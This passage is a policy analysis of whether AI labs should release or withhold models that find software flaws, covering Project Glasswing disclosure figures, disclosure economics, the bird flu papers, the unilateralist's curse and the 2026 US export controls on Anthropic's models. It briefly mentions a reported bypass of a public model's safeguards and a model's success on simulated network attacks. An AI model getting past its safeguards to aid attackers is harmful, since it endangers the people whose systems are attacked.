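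Restrictions can also drive users to products with weaker safeguards. After US government controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, the Stimson Center warned that other countries might turn to Chinese models to avoid depending on American AI. Investigators at Hugging Face had to switch to an open model when hosted ones refused to help. If attackers switch to models they can run privately, the host can no longer detect them, so a stricter filter could lead to more attacks even if it blocks more requests.

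Ceasing to publish research can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on such work, so it is unclear how much difference the letter made.

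Announcing a dangerous model sends other companies a strong signal that one may be worth building. Schneier on Security notes that soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that its own GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for the general public. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's announcement inspired OpenAI's model, since OpenAI could hardly have built one in a week. The announcement was more useful to companies that had not yet decided whether such a model was worth the cost. A laboratory that wants to warn defenders cannot avoid telling these companies too, but it can leave out how it trained the model.

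### Who gains more from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe set out to judge whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, they ask two main questions:

- *Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?* They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- *Could they use it?* They have to come across the research and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or further knowledge. Sometimes they can also turn defensive knowledge into an attack, as with Grover's detector.

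The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

- *How many more people would work on a defence* if they knew about the problem?
- *Does a good defence exist?* Some weaknesses need only a small change, while others are part of how the system works.
- *How hard is it to get the defence to everyone?* A website's owner can change its code once for all visitors, but a new lock protects only one door.

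According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves. A competent criminal could gain a lot from a paper on finding software flaws, while a state agency may already know what is in it and a novice may be unable to use it. Who falls into the zone also depends on what a laboratory publishes. Ideas help experts who nearly had them already, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

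They leave out the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Instead, they would have researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This stops researchers from using one another as an excuse. But it addresses what the whole field should do, and a laboratory whose rival will publish next week regardless still has to make its own decision.

These factors favour publishing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers may install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. The same factors weigh against publishing a method for making a dangerous virus. There is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and even when scientists can make a vaccine,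 somebody has to manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Flaws in mechanical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were thinking mostly of AI that imitates people. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A model that finds software flaws seems closer to the cases where publication helps security, but only if programmers can keep up with repairing the flaws it finds.

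### How long should a software flaw stay secret?

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an industry convention of disclosing the flaw publicly after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a software flaw should be kept secret. In their model, a public body sets the period of secrecy and the software maker decides when to release a patch. The maker typically waits longer than is best for society, because its customers suffer most of the losses from attacks. The public body can get the patch released sooner by shortening the period, since attacks will increase if the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready. But a period that is too short exposes customers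 to those attacks.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows both dangers. Suppose a patch that takes *t* weeks costs the maker $100,000/*t*, because rushing is expensive. Attacks cost customers $4,000 a week while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a week once it is public, and they stop when the patch comes out. The maker bears a quarter of these losses and releases the patch on the date that minimizes its own total cost.

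| When the flaw becomes public | When the maker patches it | Total cost to maker and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the patch is ready | Week 10 | $50,000 |
| After 5 weeks | Week 5 | $40,000 |
| Immediately | Early in week 4 | About $158,000 |

Immediate disclosure produces the fastest repair and by far the most harm. With no deadline, the maker takes twice as long as it should. With a deadline between these extremes, the maker finishes just in time, so attackers never use the public information. Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure, except that attackers acquire a substitute instead of rediscovering a flaw.

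The evidence suggests that disclosure speeds up repair. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from CERT, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. On any given day, a software maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to patch it if the flaw was public. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws. Google's Project Zero, which gives makers 90 days before it publishes, reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, and makers fixed 351 of them. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so this high rate doesn't show how much the deadline helped.

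Faster repair does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that when a maker patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it rose sharply and then gradually declined. As with the Firefox fixes, the patch showed attackers where to look. Judging a policy only by the number of patches would overlook these attacks.

AI changes in two ways how long it is best to wait before disclosing a flaw. It makes secret flaws easier for attackers to find, which is a reason to disclose sooner. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, another economic model, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. AI also helps attackers turn a small clue into a working exploit. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's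 argument that this makes the usual period of secrecy less effective, because open-source projects often reveal clues in public before a patch is ready. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster. But a shorter deadline would mostly help attackers unless more people were available to write and install patches.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. By then H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with US government money. To help prevent a pandemic, they wanted to find out which mutations let the virus spread. Health officials could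 then watch for those mutations in birds and prepare vaccines early, but the same knowledge could help somebody start a pandemic.

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had never asked for such a restriction. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

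The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air had not died. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations would help surveillance, and it judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. Secrecy was also harder because the government had no workable system for giving the details only to trusted scientists. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce that result. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

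The dispute changed the funding rules more than it changed the papers. In 2012 the US government told its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for possible misuse. In October 2014 it stopped paying for new experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy. The board reviewed two finished papers, but these rules apply much earlier, when a government decides whether to fund an experiment.

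Some of the promised benefits came. The US Centers for Disease Control listed important H5N1 mutations so that laboratories could check new samples for them. In 2014 a group of flu scientists led by Stacey Schultz-Cherry wrote that such findings help them decide which strains to prepare vaccines for. But that year Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that a mutation's effect depends on the strain, and that surveillance was too patchy to catch most dangerous viruses in time.

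A later discovery gave both sides some support. In 2024, after H5N1 had spread among American dairy cattle, Ting-Hui Lin and colleagues found that a single mutation could make the cattle strain's surface protein prefer human-type cells, while earlier strains had needed several. Both 2012 papers had identified this mutation, so researchers knew where to look. But a checklist based on older strains would have understated how close the cattle strain was to becoming dangerous. The virus would also need other changes to spread between people.

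Nobody is known to have used the papers for an attack, and there is no clear evidence that they prevented a pandemic. The risk of accidents in such experiments is also disputed. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of this work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, or between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an outbreak was likely less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to say with confidence whether the research reduced or increased the expected deaths from flu.

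### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defender-first programme, has produced much better data. When it began in April 2026, Anthropic said over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

By 22 May, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

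Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower to benefit. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and had outside security firms check many of the results before reporting them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public counts of reports and patches in May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

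| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period, while Anthropic reported about 21. At their current rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The true backlog is smaller because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check will be wrong.

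In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws they had heard about, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code directly, while volunteers have to deal with an outsider's report.

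Critics judged the results more harshly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and called this a "staggering failure". The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates, flaws that someone had already reported. VulnCheck had warned in September that this would happen if Anthropic held findings for too long. Earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

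The figure of 217 understates what the project achieved. The count on Anthropic's dashboard is 629, and Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard figure was 421 and the other was 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. It is also unfair to compare the fixes with all 37,966 findings, since maintainers had heard about only 13 per cent of them. But on either count, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still not marked as repaired.

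The delay came largely from checking the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in October that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can request if they agree to check the results themselves.

Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used download tool curl, had a problem with false alarms. He assessed 25 of the reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other software, had too many real reports to handle. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that the maintainer received 372 reports and spotted no false ones. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its rules call for a public fix within 24 hours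 of learning about a flaw.

The severity of the flaws matters as much as their number. Among the flaws whose ratings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could be because few of the flaws were useful to attackers, or because defenders patched the useful ones in time.

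Glasswing does not appear to have defeated its own purpose. The flaws already existed, and partners fixed many that a public release would have let attackers find at the same time. But the months of restriction helped volunteer projects much less than they could have. Anthropic also now holds a list of tens of thousands of possible flaws in other people's software, most of which the maintainers don't know about. If someone stole that list, the search for flaws would have helped the attackers it was meant to stop.

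More recently, Anthropic has offered defenders the results of its strongest model but not the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code since August, and that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. This gets findings to more defenders without giving attackers the model, but a volunteer who already has 372 reports would probably benefit more from someone to help fix them.

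### A test for a single aim

To check whether release or secrecy would defeat its own purpose, a laboratory can name its aim and estimate the decision's net effect on that aim alone. The aim has to be measurable, such as fewer successful attacks on hospitals over the next two years. "Safety" is too vague, because almost any result can pass for an improvement in it. The laboratory should also write the aim down before it decides. Otherwise, if attacks don't fall as hoped, it can cite the number of flaws found instead.

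Suppose a laboratory plans to withhold a model that finds software flaws for six months to reduce attacks on hospitals. It expects casual criminals to carry out ten fewer attacks a month, or 60 in all. But it also expects 25 additional attacks through flaws that hospitals could have repaired with the model, and five more by criminals who switch from the laboratory's monitored service to an open model. By these estimates, the policy prevents a net 30 attacks and so serves its aim.

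Now suppose a rival publishes an equally good model after two months. Withholding then prevents only 20 attacks by casual criminals. If the excluded hospitals lack the hardware to run the rival's model, their unrepaired flaws still lead to 25 attacks, and the five criminals have still moved. The policy causes ten more attacks than it prevents. The laboratory could fix this by scanning the hospitals' software for them or by ending the restriction early.

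When the estimates are as far apart as they were for bird flu, the test cannot show whether a policy helps or harms its aim, but it can still show which estimate to improve first. In the hospital example, that is the rival's release date, because withholding backfires if the rival publishes within three months and the other figures stay the same.

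## Who is entitled to decide?

Even a careful laboratory can misjudge the effects of a release. If several laboratories have similar models, the public gets the capability as soon as one laboratory wrongly decides that release is safe, whatever the others decided. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each of several actors can do something alone that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement.

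### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the weights of a similar model, and publication would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly and has an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the wrong answer. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. That chance would be 10 per cent with one laboratory and about 88 per cent with twenty.

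Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of many estimates would be fairly accurate. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in larger groups. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

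In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish his neutron results in 1939 was similar, because one physicist's refusal to keep quiet was enough to end the group's secrecy.

The 65 per cent figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. But AI laboratories read the same research and often use the same outside testers, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a harmful release would be only 10 per cent. Commercial pressure, however, increases the risk. If the prospect of sales raised each laboratory's chance of error to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one published would be 89 per cent, again assuming independence.

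### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which actors in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is often the best first step, but laboratories may be unable to discuss a dangerous capability without spreading it, and well-informed people may still disagree.

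An actor can also adjust its own estimate of the benefit of acting. A laboratory's decision to publish makes a difference only if no other laboratory would publish, so it should estimate the benefit as if all the others had considered publishing and declined. Their refusal would be strong evidence that it had missed something. In a numerical example from Bostrom and colleagues, with benefits measured in units of the typical error, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

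Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what they do, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it under guidelines agreed at a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

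A majority vote would work well in the example of the ten laboratories, because at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in 6,800 if their errors are independent. But the vote offers no protection if a laboratory that loses it publishes anyway.

### Does deference favour doing nothing?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether history supports their principle. Many people who made the world better acted against the views of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or going to prison already put strong pressure on people to conform, so a general rule of deference would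 make useful dissent even rarer.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders, such as the public he informed.

How far deference favours inaction depends on the voting rule. Suppose that publishing a model would do good, and each of the ten laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of thinking otherwise. If publication needs at least six votes, the group will wrongly block it about 0.16 per cent of the time. If every laboratory has a veto, the group will block it 65 per cent of the time. The same curse then works in reverse, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have such a veto and have often used it.

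The objection also applies more strongly to some people than to others. An employee who wants to expose a danger risks her job, so she probably needs encouragement more than another reason to keep quiet. A company that wants to release a profitable model has investors and customers urging it on. Deference is therefore more useful as a rule for the company.

Holding a vote still requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act leaves out anyone who could have developed the ability but thought doing so would be wrong. If two AI companies build a dangerous model and eight decline to, a vote between the two builders will be biased towards release. They also describe a case in which two of three possible actors favour an action that would affect millions of people, nearly all of whom oppose it. It may be fairer to let the people affected vote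 too.

### Companies as judges of their own products

A company that judges its own model has money at stake whichever way it decides. Releasing the model brings in customers, but restricting it lets the company charge more for scarce access, make it harder for rivals to train on the model's answers, and advertise how powerful the model must be. A company that restricts a model because it is short of computing power could even present the restriction as a precaution. Neither decision shows by itself that the company put safety first.

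When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics including Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, said that "too dangerous to release" was marketing. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, accepts that the charge may be partly true, since the announcement was bound to excite customers. It still argues that dismissing Anthropic's warning would be naive and dangerous.

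OpenAI restricted its own models too. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), in May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, and even they could not use it to write malware. OpenAI also had a public version with stricter safeguards, so Altman could consistently say that Anthropic had restricted too much, but not that every such restriction was a sales pitch.

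The best evidence against the charge comes from a government body that does not sell models. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network.

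These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger. Its motives remain unclear, because a true warning can also be good advertising. But outsiders who can test the model themselves can judge a restriction without knowing the company's motives.

In June the conflict of interest was reversed. The US government thought Fable 5 was unsafe, and Anthropic, which by then had strong financial reasons to play down a danger, argued that it was not. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed papers to sell shares to the public. Anthropic argued that weaker public models could find the same software flaws, a claim others could check. It also said that government researchers at CAISI considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The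 researchers' judgment is better evidence than the company's opinion, though the public heard about it from the company.

### The US government intervenes

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and the government would help choose those partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing. Its stated purpose was to strengthen the country's defences without slowing innovation.

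Ten days later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had introduced on 9 June. The ban applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

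The administration cited national security. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile actors could get past the public model's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a group linked to China, but relies on anonymous sources for this.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail. It called the bypass narrow and argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading company could release a new model. Anthropic did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

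The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or online access to one as an export. It had concluded in three published opinions that online access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the missing authority. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact, but knows of no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn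 the directive.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards, and report malicious activity to the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

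Officials can point out that they got a better filter and closer cooperation within three weeks. Anthropic can reply that it was already working with the government, and that a warning would have produced the filter without cutting off every customer. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though the company supplied most of it. In Anthropic's tests, every model, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in the report that had alarmed officials.

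The government's treatment of OpenAI made the decision harder to understand. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the government did not stop the release, although the updated model scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Axios also mentions reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but officials in a dispute with a company have a conflict of interest of their own and should not be the only judges of whether its product is safe.

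### Twenty approved customers

Later in June, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. About 20 companies received a preview of the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

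OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it would keep the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. OpenAI also said the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety framework. The model found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in stages partly because such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

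CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public in July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described the administration as giving OpenAI a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

The official was right about the executive order, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's best models offline. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics warned that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could decide which companies reach the market.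 In this respect, a formal licence would be better than an informal request, because the law could specify what a company had to prove and let it challenge a refusal in court.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the United States government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified papers. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it.

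According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but thought the benefits were greater.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary ban in March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly preventing it would limit the magazine's freedom to publish. In September another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

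The case shows both the value and the limits of a court. *The Progressive* could argue its side before a judge who had to give reasons, whereas Anthropic received its order in a letter on a Friday afternoon. A government may need to act that fast in an emergency, but a law could make such an order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. But the court could restrain only the people before it. Morland had used public sources, so anyone patient enough could repeat his work, and the ban lasted only until somebody else published. A court order against one AI company would have the same weakness if a foreign company were about to publish the weights of an equally capable model.

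### People with no vote

The June directive divided users by nationality, so it barred a Canadian engineer at an American hospital but not an American criminal. Nationality may be some guide to the risk that a foreign intelligence service will get hold of a model, but it is a poor substitute for vetting individual users.

Defenders outside the United States also waited longer. When Mythos 5 began to return in late June, the first approved users were American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. Axios reports that access to Mythos was a major subject at that month's G7 summit. CMS, citing Politico, noted in the spring that the European Union was largely left out of discussions about the model. OpenAI, by contrast, expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea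 and the EU. Other countries' access to the best defensive tools therefore depended on decisions by two American companies and the US government, none of which answered to those countries' voters.

Foreign hospitals still receive fixes to widely used software, but these fixes do not help with flaws in a national health-records system that no approved organisation maintains.

Small organisations have a similar problem within the United States. If a laboratory and a government must agree on 20 names quickly, they will probably choose companies that both already know. The executive order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could correct much of the imbalance, but these organisations still depend on officials to consider them.

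The people most exposed to the risk, such as hospital patients, often have no connection with the model. They could hardly vote on every release, since they have neither the time to study each model nor access to classified tests. But a legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to judge whether a particular model exceeds that level. Airline passengers rely on this arrangement when they board planes they haven't inspected. A legislature represents only its own country's citizens, however, so patients elsewhere would still need their governments to have some say through an international agreement.

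### Four ways to decide

The main alternatives to company discretion are a government licence, a review by an independent board, and an international agreement. Each has different weaknesses:

| Who decides | Accountability | Expertise | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Mainly to its owners and customers | Knows the model best, but may know little about hospitals or weapons | Hours | Its own models |
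| A government, through licences | To courts and voters, if it publishes its criteria and reasons | Has secret intelligence, but must recruit AI specialists | Usually weeks or months | Companies within its jurisdiction |
| An independent board | Depends on who appoints it and whether it must explain itself | Can combine several fields, if it gets full access | Days or weeks, if it is already in place | Companies that join or that a law covers |
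| Countries, by agreement | To each country's own citizens, and only indirectly | Can pool the knowledge of many governments | Years to negotiate | Widest, but only where members comply |

If each company decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse remains. A national licence removes it within one country, provided that the licensing office makes good decisions, but the same problem then arises among governments. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the nation with the most favourable view of an action is then the most likely to allow it. If five countries each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly licensing a harmful release, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41 per cent. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so an American licence could not have stopped their release.

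An international agreement could deal with this, but not if every member had a veto over every release. Negotiating one would also take years, while open models have been catching up with closed ones in months.

The best arrangement probably depends on whether the decision is reversible. A company should not need permission to delay releasing its own model, but someone independent should review a long restriction, because the company may be protecting its profits. The case for requiring outside approval, and eventually an international rule, is strongest when a company wants to publish the weights of a very dangerous model, because they cannot be recalled. For hosted models, which a company can withdraw, a quick review by a standing board would usually be enough.

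### Rules in December 2026

Under US federal policy, a company can still release a model without a licence. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

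The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models, and to hire outside auditors, by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Audits could give outsiders some of the evidence that was missing in June. But as Seger and colleagues warned, a company that hires its own auditor can choose a friendly one. The accord also gives auditors no power to stop a release if they find a problem.

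According to CMS, as of spring 2026 California requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

The EU's rules are stricter. Companies that have signed its code of practice, including Anthropic, must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a highly capable model on the European market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. From 2 August, the European Commission was due to have the power to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It is unclear whether these rules cover a model that is unavailable in Europe but that someone elsewhere uses to attack European computers. A restricted American model could therefore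 endanger Europeans while their regulators have no clear authority over it.

### What would settle the dispute?

Part of the disagreement is about who makes the fewest mistakes, and a record of predictions would help answer that. Before each major release, the laboratory, the government's testers and an independent panel could each write a prediction of how much harm the model will cause over the next six months and whether the safeguards will hold. After enough releases, the record might show that companies underestimate the danger, or that officials exaggerate it. It would be less informative about models that stay private, because nobody can observe the attacks that a release would have caused. If a rival released a similar model, the results would partly test the predictions about the private one.

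Companies and governments also need a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a failure by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Had the scale existed in June, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about the scores. But companies benefit from low scores, so independent testers should assign them.

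The courts could decide whether existing export law covers online access to a model. Congress could instead settle the question by passing a statute that sets out the standard, the evidence required and the right to appeal.

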